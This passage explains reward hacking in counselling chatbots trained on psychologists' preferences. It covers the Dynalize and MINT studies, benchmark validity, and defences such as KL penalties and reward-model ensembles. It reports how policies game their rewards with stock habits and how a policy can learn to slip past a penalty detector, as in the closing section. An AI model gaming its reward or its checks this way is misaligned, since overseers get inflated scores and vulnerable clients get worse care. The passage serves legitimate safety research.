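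Baldo and colleagues had a second language model look for undesirable patterns in highly scored replies. (They did this in a parallel run, as part of the remedy described below, and then checked the policy trained on the reward model alone for the same patterns.) It described 20. These are the main ones, with invented examples for the client who dreads tomorrow's presentation:

| Habit | Example |
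|---|---|
| Opening with filler | "Okay, so" |
| Stacking questions | "What's the worst part? Did you sleep? Who'll be there?" |
| Restating at length | Three sentences repeating that the talk is tomorrow and the client feels sick |
| Explaining unasked | A short lecture on how slow breathing calms the nervous system |
| Crediting the client with an insight too early | "You've just noticed that the dread is about being judged" |
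| Offering a menu | "We could plan the first slide, or would you rather talk about work?" |

The rest of the list includes hedged questions, comments on how the conversation will proceed, dashes between nearly every clause, and repeated assurances that an exercise won't be a burden.

On 1,000 conversations kept out of training, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end of training, more than 90 per cent of replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns. Training on psychologists' preferences almost tripled the average number of these faults per reply, to more than four, so the policy must have started with roughly one and a half.

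In one published case, a client is asked whether they could pause when they felt irritated, and answers in three words that the irritation "kinda took over". The trained policy replies with about 200 words. It opens with "Okay", recounts the client's week, identifies the pause as what was missing, mentions a family brunch that morning, offers three exercises, and asks which would be workable.

In another, a client says that what made them smile today was meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream. The policy's reply includes praise for the lovely image and a question about what she was like "on that first date". The reply has the warm tone and the question that a psychologist might like, but it mistakes today's outing for a first date. One misreading doesn't show that misreadings became more common.

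### Why a habit that is harmless once becomes a fault

Opening a reply with "Okay" is fine, and a psychologist choosing between two replies to the same message might reasonably prefer the one that sounds more relaxed. The trouble comes from training a model on that preference.

Suppose the reward model gives replies that open with "Okay" a bonus of 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a preference of only 52.5 per cent, all else being equal. Let *p* be the share of replies that open this way and δ the bonus. On average, a GRPO update raises the log-odds of the habit in proportion to

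δ · p · (1 − p)

This is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1. The size of the bonus determines how fast the habit spreads, but not where it stops. Unless a KL penalty or another part of the reward limits it, an opening word preferred only slightly more than half the time can end up in nearly every reply. The calculation simplifies by treating the choice of opening word as independent of the rest of the reply.

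Pairwise comparisons don't contain the information that would prevent this repetition, because nobody asks the psychologists how many replies in a session should begin the same way. The reward model sees the conversation so far, but in this run that conversation came from the dataset, so it never included the policy's own previous "Okay".

If the counsellor acknowledges every message, whatever it says, the client can't tell from the acknowledgement whether the counsellor understood. Asking two questions in one message may be useful once, but if every message has two, the client who drinks on weeknights can always answer the easier one. And if the counsellor always states the insight first, the client gets little practice at reaching their own. A psychologist who annotated conversations for Pombal and colleagues raised a similar objection when a model offered four options to a patient with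 severe depression and little energy. The psychologist thought the patient would not be able to handle them.

Some of these habits can do harm even once, if an insight is wrong or a lecture delays something urgent. Others are ordinary counselling skills, such as reflection (briefly restating what the client said) and explaining how an exercise works, which is part of CBT.

Baldo and colleagues found a cruder version of the same spread in a second experiment, on creative writing. They trained the policy on a public reward model fitted to readers' preferences between stories. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's written reasoning also changed, although the reward never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

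### Writing penalties while the policy trains

To counter these habits, the team built a method called Dynalize. It keeps the preference reward model as the main reward and subtracts penalties that a language model writes during training:

r = r_preference − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies with their preference scores and labels showing whether training is making them more or less likely. It looks for faults in the replies that are becoming more likely. A fault has to appear in replies to at least two different messages, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty covers it. At most one new penalty is added to the list each time. A smaller language model then checks every reply against the whole list. A penalty is removed once no sampled reply triggers it.

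Suppose one reply opens with "Okay", restates the client's message over three sentences and asks two questions, and gets a preference score of 1.4. Another asks one plain question and gets 1.0. If these are the only two replies in the group, the first has an advantage of +0.2, so training favours it. Three penalties would lower its reward to −0.1 and its advantage to −0.55.

A penalty cancels out when every reply in a group triggers it, so its timing matters. If 60 per cent of replies open with "Okay", almost every group of 16 contains some that don't, and the policy can learn from the difference. At 99 per cent, every reply would open with "Okay" in about 85 per cent of groups. In the Dynalize run, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties, and it declined only after the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it.

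With Dynalize, the policy peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and finished at 3.80, while the policy trained on the reward model alone finished at 3.37. Both fell from their best scores, but the Dynalize policy fell much less. It averaged 3.84 over the last 50 steps and scored higher than the other policy on every axis, with the largest lead on communication (3.66 against 2.52). It replied to the client whose irritation took over in about 30 words, asking what that had looked like in the moment.

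Dynalize's lead in the last 50 steps shrinks to 0.15 when the comparison is with the ordinary run at its best point, and nearly half of that lead comes from communication. This is still a fair result for Dynalize, since a developer who wanted to stop the ordinary run at that point could find it only by running the benchmark on many versions.

The remedy, Dynalize, reduced the reward only slightly. Preference scores in the last 50 steps averaged 0.92 with Dynalize and 1.00 in the ordinary run without it. If these scores are on the scale on which the reward model was fitted, psychologists would choose the ordinary run's reply about 52 per cent of the time, so those habits earned the policy almost no extra reward. In creative writing the gap was much larger, 10.93 against 12.19, which on the same assumption corresponds to the ordinary run's reply being chosen 78 per cent of the time. On EQ-Bench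 Creative Writing, an outside benchmark, the Dynalize run finished at 60.5 out of 100, while the ordinary run peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8.

Some of the penalties look doubtful as clinical advice. One applies when a counsellor introduces an observation with words like "tell me if this misses the mark". That phrase adds length, but it also invites the client to disagree, which a counsellor who cares about autonomy may want. Another discourages turning to plans for tomorrow when the client has been talking about today. The instructions to GLM 5.2 specify narrow penalties that good replies won't trigger by accident, but Baldo and colleagues don't report that psychologists checked the list.

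The check for duplicates also missed a good deal of overlap. Five of the 20 penalties are for unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. If several were active together, a reply could have lost a point or more for one paragraph about the nervous system, while it might have lost nothing for a question that missed what the client had said.

### Longer conversations and a corrected reward model

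The habits might disappear if the reward model scored each reply with the policy's earlier replies as context. It could then give a reply a lower score for opening with "Okay" when the previous three had done the same. In a further run, the policy therefore wrote up to four replies per conversation to a client simulated by another language model. The reward was the average preference score of those replies.

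Training on clinicians' preferences did not change the overall pattern. The MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, though with Dynalize the score stayed high. The model again stacked questions and offered menus of options. Its new habits included praising a client's minor remark as "clever" or "perfect" and ending with a stock question about whether there was anything else to discuss. Perhaps the psychologists' comparisons rarely included a counsellor who repeats the same opening, so the reward model did not learn to penalise repetition.

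The penalties in this run were also not well designed to discourage repetition. A conversation lost 0.5 for each distinct penalty that any of its replies triggered, so the deduction was the same whether one reply or four opened with "Okay".

Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model. They selected replies produced during training that triggered no penalty and had preference scores in the top quarter, and paired each with a reply to the same message that triggered at least one penalty. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs to the original set of about 30,000, then trained a new reward model and a new policy.

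The MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward climbed. The team lists 15 penalties from this run and describes most of them as different from the first set. That is roughly right, but at least six overlap with it, including those for stacked questions, long restatement and lectures on clinical evidence. So the new pairs didn't fully remove even the faults they targeted.

One of the policy's new habits, almost the reverse of an old one, was to sometimes close a conversation with a fragment such as "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. The new reward model may have learned to reward brevity in itself.

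The usual test for a reward model would not have revealed any of this, since the original scored 78.48 per cent on the test pairs and the new one 78.61. No psychologist ranked the new pairs. A reply could count as preferred only if the old reward model scored it highly, so any bias that the penalties missed could pass into the new model.

Theory also gives little reason to expect much from 15,000 more pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much real improvement a policy can get from a reward model trained on *M* comparisons. With *K* as the limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, the improvement grows roughly as

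√(min(log M, K))

Once the number of comparisons is what limits progress, moving the policy further from its starting point brings no further real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 45,000 raises √(log M) by about 2 per cent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but those used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of their quality. Baldo and colleagues chose theirs to correct known faults, which could make each pair more useful.

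A single round of retraining doesn't show whether many rounds would work. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites an analysis in which repeated retraining on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

### How far can MindEval be trusted?

The conversations and the counselling reward model are private, so nobody outside Sword Health can repeat the main experiment. The creative writing run used public prompts, a public reward model and an outside benchmark, and it produced the same rise and fall, so the pattern is probably not an accident of the company's data. Each training curve comes from one run, but the decline appeared in all four settings.

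MindEval comes from the same company, Sword Health, and three of its six authors also worked on Dynalize. *Introducing MindEval* says the company built the benchmark for its own development needs. The company has released the code, prompts and annotations. It has an obvious interest in a benchmark that favours its method, but the central finding here is that training on the company's own reward model made its counsellor worse.

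To test the judge, Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists score 60 conversations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The judge's overall scores reached 0.38 with the average psychologist, while pairs of psychologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. The judge's agreement with psychologists was highest for communication (0.48), the axis that declined most in the Sword Health run, and lowest for alliance (0.17). The fall in alliance therefore deserves much less confidence than the fall in communication.

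That test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Because GLM 5.2 had both written the penalties and judged the results, Baldo and colleagues had two more models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score the same conversations. Their scores showed the same decline and put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 in the last 50 steps, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) also supports comparing models in this way. Five language models judged five counsellors on MindEval. The scores depended heavily on the judge, with one counsellor's average ranging from 1.69 to 3.38, but four of the five judges ranked the counsellors identically. Those counsellors differed far more than two versions of one policy do, so judges may agree less when comparing such versions. Agreement between judges may also reflect a shared bias. In *Inside MindEval*, Pombal reports that the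 three judges his team tried agreed more with one another than with the psychologists.

A bigger problem is that Baldo and colleagues used a version of the MindEval judge prompt that lowers every score if more than a tenth of the counsellor's messages exceed four sentences. Pombal and colleagues had found that this rule alone cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's communication score from 3.11 to 2.05, a bigger drop than the 0.77 in the Sword Health run. Training on the reward model made replies longer, so some of the measured decline, perhaps a large part, may come from the length rule. The agreement between the three judges doesn't rule this out, because they all rated the same conversations. Baldo and colleagues report no scores without the rule.

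Long replies are a fault in counselling. One of the MindEval psychologists described having to reread them several times to understand them. But a score that falls because of length is weak evidence that the clinical judgement in the reply got worse.

The penalties also resemble those in the benchmark. The instructions to GLM 5.2 list length, stacked questions, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as typical things to look for, and MindEval's communication axis gives low marks for repeated phrases and templated replies. Dynalize was partly training the policy to avoid what the benchmark penalises. The instructions may also have shaped the list of habits, since a model told to look for stacked questions is likely to find some. The growth of "Okay" to 60 per cent is firmer evidence because anyone can count it without a judge.

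Testing on simulated patients may understate the harm. Pombal and colleagues' psychologists found that these patients shared too openly and accepted suggestions too readily. A simulated patient carries on after a reply with three questions and a lecture, when a real client might stop answering. MindEval also leaves out imminent self-harm and other crises, so neither run tests how these habits affect a client in danger.

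Baldo and colleagues do not report psychologists' ratings of the finished policies. The reward model predicts that psychologists would slightly prefer the replies from the ordinary run, while the LLM judges prefer those from Dynalize. A blinded comparison by clinicians, like the one for TherapyGym, could show whether the reward model or the judges are closer to clinical opinion. Finding out whether either policy helps clients would take a trial, and neither has had one.

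## How can gaming be detected and limited?

The Sword Health team found the decline by running a benchmark and searching the replies for patterns, not by looking at the reward. Developers can plan such checks before training. There is evidence for most of the five steps below, but nobody has tested them together.

### Five steps for detecting gaming

The first step is to log each reward component separately, along with how much it varies within each group of replies. A composite reward might rise from 1.5 to 1.9 because empathy gained 0.6 while reasoning lost 0.2, and the total alone would not show the loss. The log also shows when a component has saturated. But a rising empathy score looks the same in the log whether the model has become more perceptive or is only repeating comforting words.

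A second safeguard is a held-out measure that shares no model, rubric or training data with the reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show why the data matter. They trained policies on reward models fitted to people's preferences, then evaluated the results with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen those preferences. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more gaming. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the replies that the others scored highest.

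Counselling studies rarely evaluate models with measures that are fully independent of the reward. In TherapyGym, clinicians used the same scale as the reward, and Sword Health's reward penalised faults that its benchmark also marks down. Even an independent measure misses problems it doesn't score. Developers who use it to choose weights, penalties and checkpoints are also optimising for it by hand, so they should reserve a second measure for the final decision.

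The third step is to score saved checkpoints on both the reward and the held-out measure, starting with the untrained model. A widening gap between the two shows roughly when gaming began. Small drops in the held-out score may be noise. If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 50 simulated clients, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two checkpoints' mean scores has a standard error of 0.12. This step also misses any gaming that raises both scores, such as writing longer replies when both measures favour length.

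Fourth, developers can count phrases and supportive moves that recur across unrelated clients. Eisenstein and colleagues used a simple text pattern to find lists in an assistant's answers. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but in roughly 50 per cent of the assistant's answers after training. Developers can also rank all short phrases by how much more common they have become, which will find habits nobody thought to look for.

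Counting moves such as validating or advising requires a classifier, because the wording changes. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that language models repeated their moves about twice as often as human supporters did, yet the two scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. But counting can't detect a single bad judgement, and some repetition is right, because every client who hints at suicide should get a direct question about it.

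Clinicians can read conversations from high-reward checkpoints, mixed with others from the starting model and from human counsellors, without knowing which is which. They should say which would have helped the client more before they see any rubric. The highest-scoring conversations are the best place to look for flaws in the reward, but estimating how common a fault is requires a random sample. If 1 conversation in 50 is harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 150 has a 95 per cent chance. Clinicians can notice when a model misreads a client or misses a risk, which counting phrases would not reveal. They will still disagree about close cases, and they can't tell from a transcript how the client will be in six months.

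### Staying close to the starting model

The most common general defence is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the penalised reward as

R' = R − β · ln(π(a|q) / π_0(a|q))

where π(a|q) is the probability that the policy writes reply *a* to message *q*, and π_0(a|q) is the same probability for the starting model. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a reply, that reply costs 2.3β.

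Suppose that 1 per cent of the starting model's replies open with "Okay", and that the reward model gives this opening a bonus of 0.1. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of this opening by e^(0.1/β). With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), more than 99 per cent of replies open with "Okay". With a stronger one (β = 0.1), fewer than 3 per cent do. But the stronger penalty would limit a useful habit with the same bonus just as much. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the penalty bounds how far the policy changes but does not determine the direction of the change.

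Experiments show the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. In *ODIN* (2024), a larger penalty prevented excessively long answers but made the policy win fewer comparisons. A penalty can also do harm if the starting model is worse than the one training would have produced. In a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Sword Health's policy already had some faults before training, and a strong penalty would have helped preserve them.

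*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a case where the penalty fails altogether. If the reward model occasionally overrates a reply by an enormous amount, a policy can greatly increase its reward by making a few such replies slightly more likely, which adds little to the divergence. A bounded score, such as a CTRS rating, avoids this problem, but a raw classifier logit may not.

Some recent work updates the KL penalty or does without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from periodically replacing the reference model than from a fixed or gradually weakening penalty. In counselling, each replacement would also mean that the penalty no longer discouraged the habits learned so far. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes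 that some large training runs succeed without a KL penalty, and calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it doesn't repair the reward.

Early stopping requires no change to the reward, only a held-out measure good enough to locate the peak. It would have avoided the decline at Sword Health. However, it can't remove faults the policy learned before the peak, and it ends any improvement still under way.

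### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models, which ideally make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance.

Suppose three reward models score a stock reply 3, 3 and 0, and all score a more thoughtful reply 1.5. The mean favours the stock reply, 2 to 1.5, but the lowest score favours the thoughtful one, 1.5 to 0. The third rule with λ = 0.5 also favours the thoughtful reply, 1.5 to 1, because it subtracts half the stock reply's variance of 2 from its mean.

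Their experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in the more realistic version a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, either cautious rule combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented over-optimisation without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

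Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preferences. They trained 25 reward models per task, from five pretraining runs. The models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time. Ensembles that combined models from different pretraining runs worked best. On a summarisation task, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for ensembles from one run and 85 per cent for single models.

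The ensembles still didn't stop the assistant from writing lists. Summaries doubled in length, and when the reward was for factual accuracy, they got shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble scored these changes higher, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the mathematical reason, which is that averaging removes independent errors but leaves any bias the models share. Five reward models trained on the same psychologists' choices would probably all give "Okay" its small bonus.

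An ensemble can also do badly for other reasons. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained with the variance rule won about 6 per cent of summarisation comparisons, while the paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, won 60 per cent.

### Reward models that resist unusual replies

Newer methods try to make a single reward model score more cautiously. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar replies, and reports that this limits gaming even without a KL penalty.

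Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, make the reward model compress each reply into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256. Training keeps information that helps to predict people's preferences and penalises the rest, which should make it harder for the model to rely on something like length. They then measure how far each new reply lies from the starting model's replies:

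r' = r − γ · √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here *s* is the compressed reply, μ is the average compressed reply from the starting model, and Σ describes how that model's replies vary. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where the starting model's replies vary little. The constant γ was 0.1 in the best setting.

The same distance can be used to detect gaming. A statistical test flags replies that the starting model would be very unlikely to produce, and a sharp rise in the share of flagged replies suggests gaming. Stopping training at that point gave better results than using an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

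Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models, with GPT-4 as judge. They compared the distance penalty with a KL penalty using Llama2-7B and the compressed reward model. On requests for help, the distance penalty won 57 per cent of comparisons and lost 13 per cent. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, which are closer to a crisis conversation, it won only 30 per cent and lost 24 per cent. GPT-4 also decided which replies counted as gamed, so the study includes no human check of either result.

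Examples of gaming include over-cautious replies about self-harm. In one, the model refuses to explain how to self-harm, says suicide is not a healthy way to cope, and recommends exercise, time management, sleep and a good diet. It doesn't ask whether the person is in danger or say where to get urgent help. A safety classifier that checked only for harmful instructions would not flag this reply.

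Measuring distance from the starting model has two likely weaknesses in counselling. The method may miss a habit made up of individually ordinary replies, such as repeatedly opening with "Okay". And if the starting model tends to avoid direct questions about suicide in a crisis, the method could treat such a question as an outlier.

### Rewarding a change of approach

Zhan and colleagues address repetition more directly. They use ten supportive tactics: advice, assistance, emotional expression, empowerment, information, paraphrasing, questioning, reappraisal, self-disclosure and validation. One annotator with a doctoral background in psychology had labelled 3,164 sentences, and the team trained a classifier for each tactic. The classifiers' F1 scores averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.59 for reappraisal to 0.94 for questioning.

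Stickiness measures repetition as the probability that a tactic in one reply appears again in the next. It was between 0.50 and 0.56 for three language models in real conversations with users, and 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations.

Length may explain part of this gap, but not all of it. A reply that uses five of the ten tactics will repeat about half of the previous reply's tactics by chance, and the human supporters used only two per reply. But the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if it had appeared in the previous reply than if it hadn't, while for people this made little difference.

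The team's training method, MINT, adds a reward for novelty:

r = ℓ · (quality + novelty) + format penalty

Novelty is the KL divergence between the mix of tactics in the new reply and the mix in the previous one, capped at 5. A larger divergence raises the reward here, unlike in the penalty for drift. Quality is the score from a reward model trained on the PsyCoPref data, which GPT-4o labelled. Novelty and quality are each rescaled to a range of 0 to 1 within each group of eight replies. The factor ℓ reduces the reward of any reply longer than 200 tokens.

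If the counsellor's last message to the client who drinks on weeknights was a single question, a new reply with two more questions has a novelty of 0.05, while one that paraphrases the client's dilemma and then validates it has a novelty of 1.27. If these were the only replies in the group, rescaling would turn these scores into 0 and 1.

These are the results for the larger of two models, Qwen3-4B:

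| Method | Words per reply | Empathy (1 to 5) | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing the tactics already used | 73 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Quality reward only | 205 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and novelty (MINT) | 170 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and number of tactics | 197 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |

Training on the preference reward alone increased repetition, as happened at Sword Health. Adding the novelty reward reduced stickiness, the measure of repetition, from 0.67 to 0.42. Using fewer tactics doesn't explain the drop, because MINT and the plain prompt used almost the same number. However, a prompt that listed the tactics already used led to slightly less repetition than MINT, without any training. Nearly all of MINT's gain in empathy came from the quality reward. On the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, stickiness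 was 0.51 both with the plain prompt and after MINT, so the novelty reward only cancelled the repetition that preference training had added.

The human evidence is limited. Three experts rated the 50 human conversations, and the LLM judge agreed with their median about as well as the experts agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.58). But those human replies averaged 21 words, and nobody rated the trained model's replies, which were eight times as long. In 69 conversations with other chatbots, users were less willing to use a stickier one again (correlation of −0.29). That was the only significant result among eight tests, so it may be due to chance.

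Zhan and colleagues also didn't test MINT in live conversation. The model wrote each reply as the next turn in an existing transcript, so it never had to vary its approach after its own earlier messages.

In the published samples, the larger MINT model ends its replies to three clients by asking about one small or first step, although one is burnt out after a promotion, another is considering therapy for the first time, and a third has just lost a job. Stickiness can't measure this kind of repetition. The novelty reward doesn't discourage it either, because it compares neighbouring replies in one conversation.

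### What each defence costs and covers

| Defence | Main extra cost | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Running the starting model on every reply | Large drift of any kind | Small, well-rewarded shifts and the starting model's own faults |
| Early stopping | Held-out tests at many checkpoints | Decline late in training | Faults learned before the peak |
| Ensemble | Training, storing and running several reward models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the models share |
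| Distance penalty | Training a new kind of reward model | Replies unlike the starting model's | Habits made up of ordinary replies |
| Novelty reward | Labelled sentences and a classifier for each tactic | The same moves in successive replies | Stock phrases across clients and poor clinical judgement |

Ensembles usually need the most memory and computation of these methods, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both. The ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues worked best with separate pretraining runs, which require far more computation still.

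The five defences get all their information about good counselling from the reward, the starting model or a list of tactics. If the reward favours telling an anxious client to avoid a presentation, the defences may slow the policy's shift towards that advice, but they won't identify it as harmful. A safety gate is a more direct defence against a known danger, such as a missed hint of suicide. Penalties written during training suit habits that nobody predicted.

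### When the defence becomes a proxy

One defence backfired when Zhan and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B. They rewarded the model for varying its tactics within a single reply, and it learned to use almost nine of the ten tactics at once. Empathy fell below its level before training, and the judge's score for shifting attention to the supporter rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so the model had an incentive to talk about experiences it has never had.

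The policy can also learn to game any defence that another model computes, because that model's score becomes part of what the policy optimises. Yet even a poor detector can remove the incentive for a fault. Suppose stacking questions in a reply earns a bonus of 0.1, and a detector subtracts 0.5 from each reply it flags. If it catches 60 per cent of replies with stacked questions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of others, the average penalty is 0.3 for stacking and 0.025 for not stacking. Even with the bonus, stacking lowers the average reward by 0.175.

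That calculation holds as long as the detector's misses are random. If it always misses two questions joined by "and", the policy can learn to join them, keep the bonus and avoid the penalty. The detector would then flag almost no stacked questions, though the policy was still asking them. The detector still makes the fault harder to commit, and the policy may need many more training steps to learn this workaround, which gives the developer time to notice. But to notice, the developer needs a separate check that has never been part of the reward, such as a clinician's reading.
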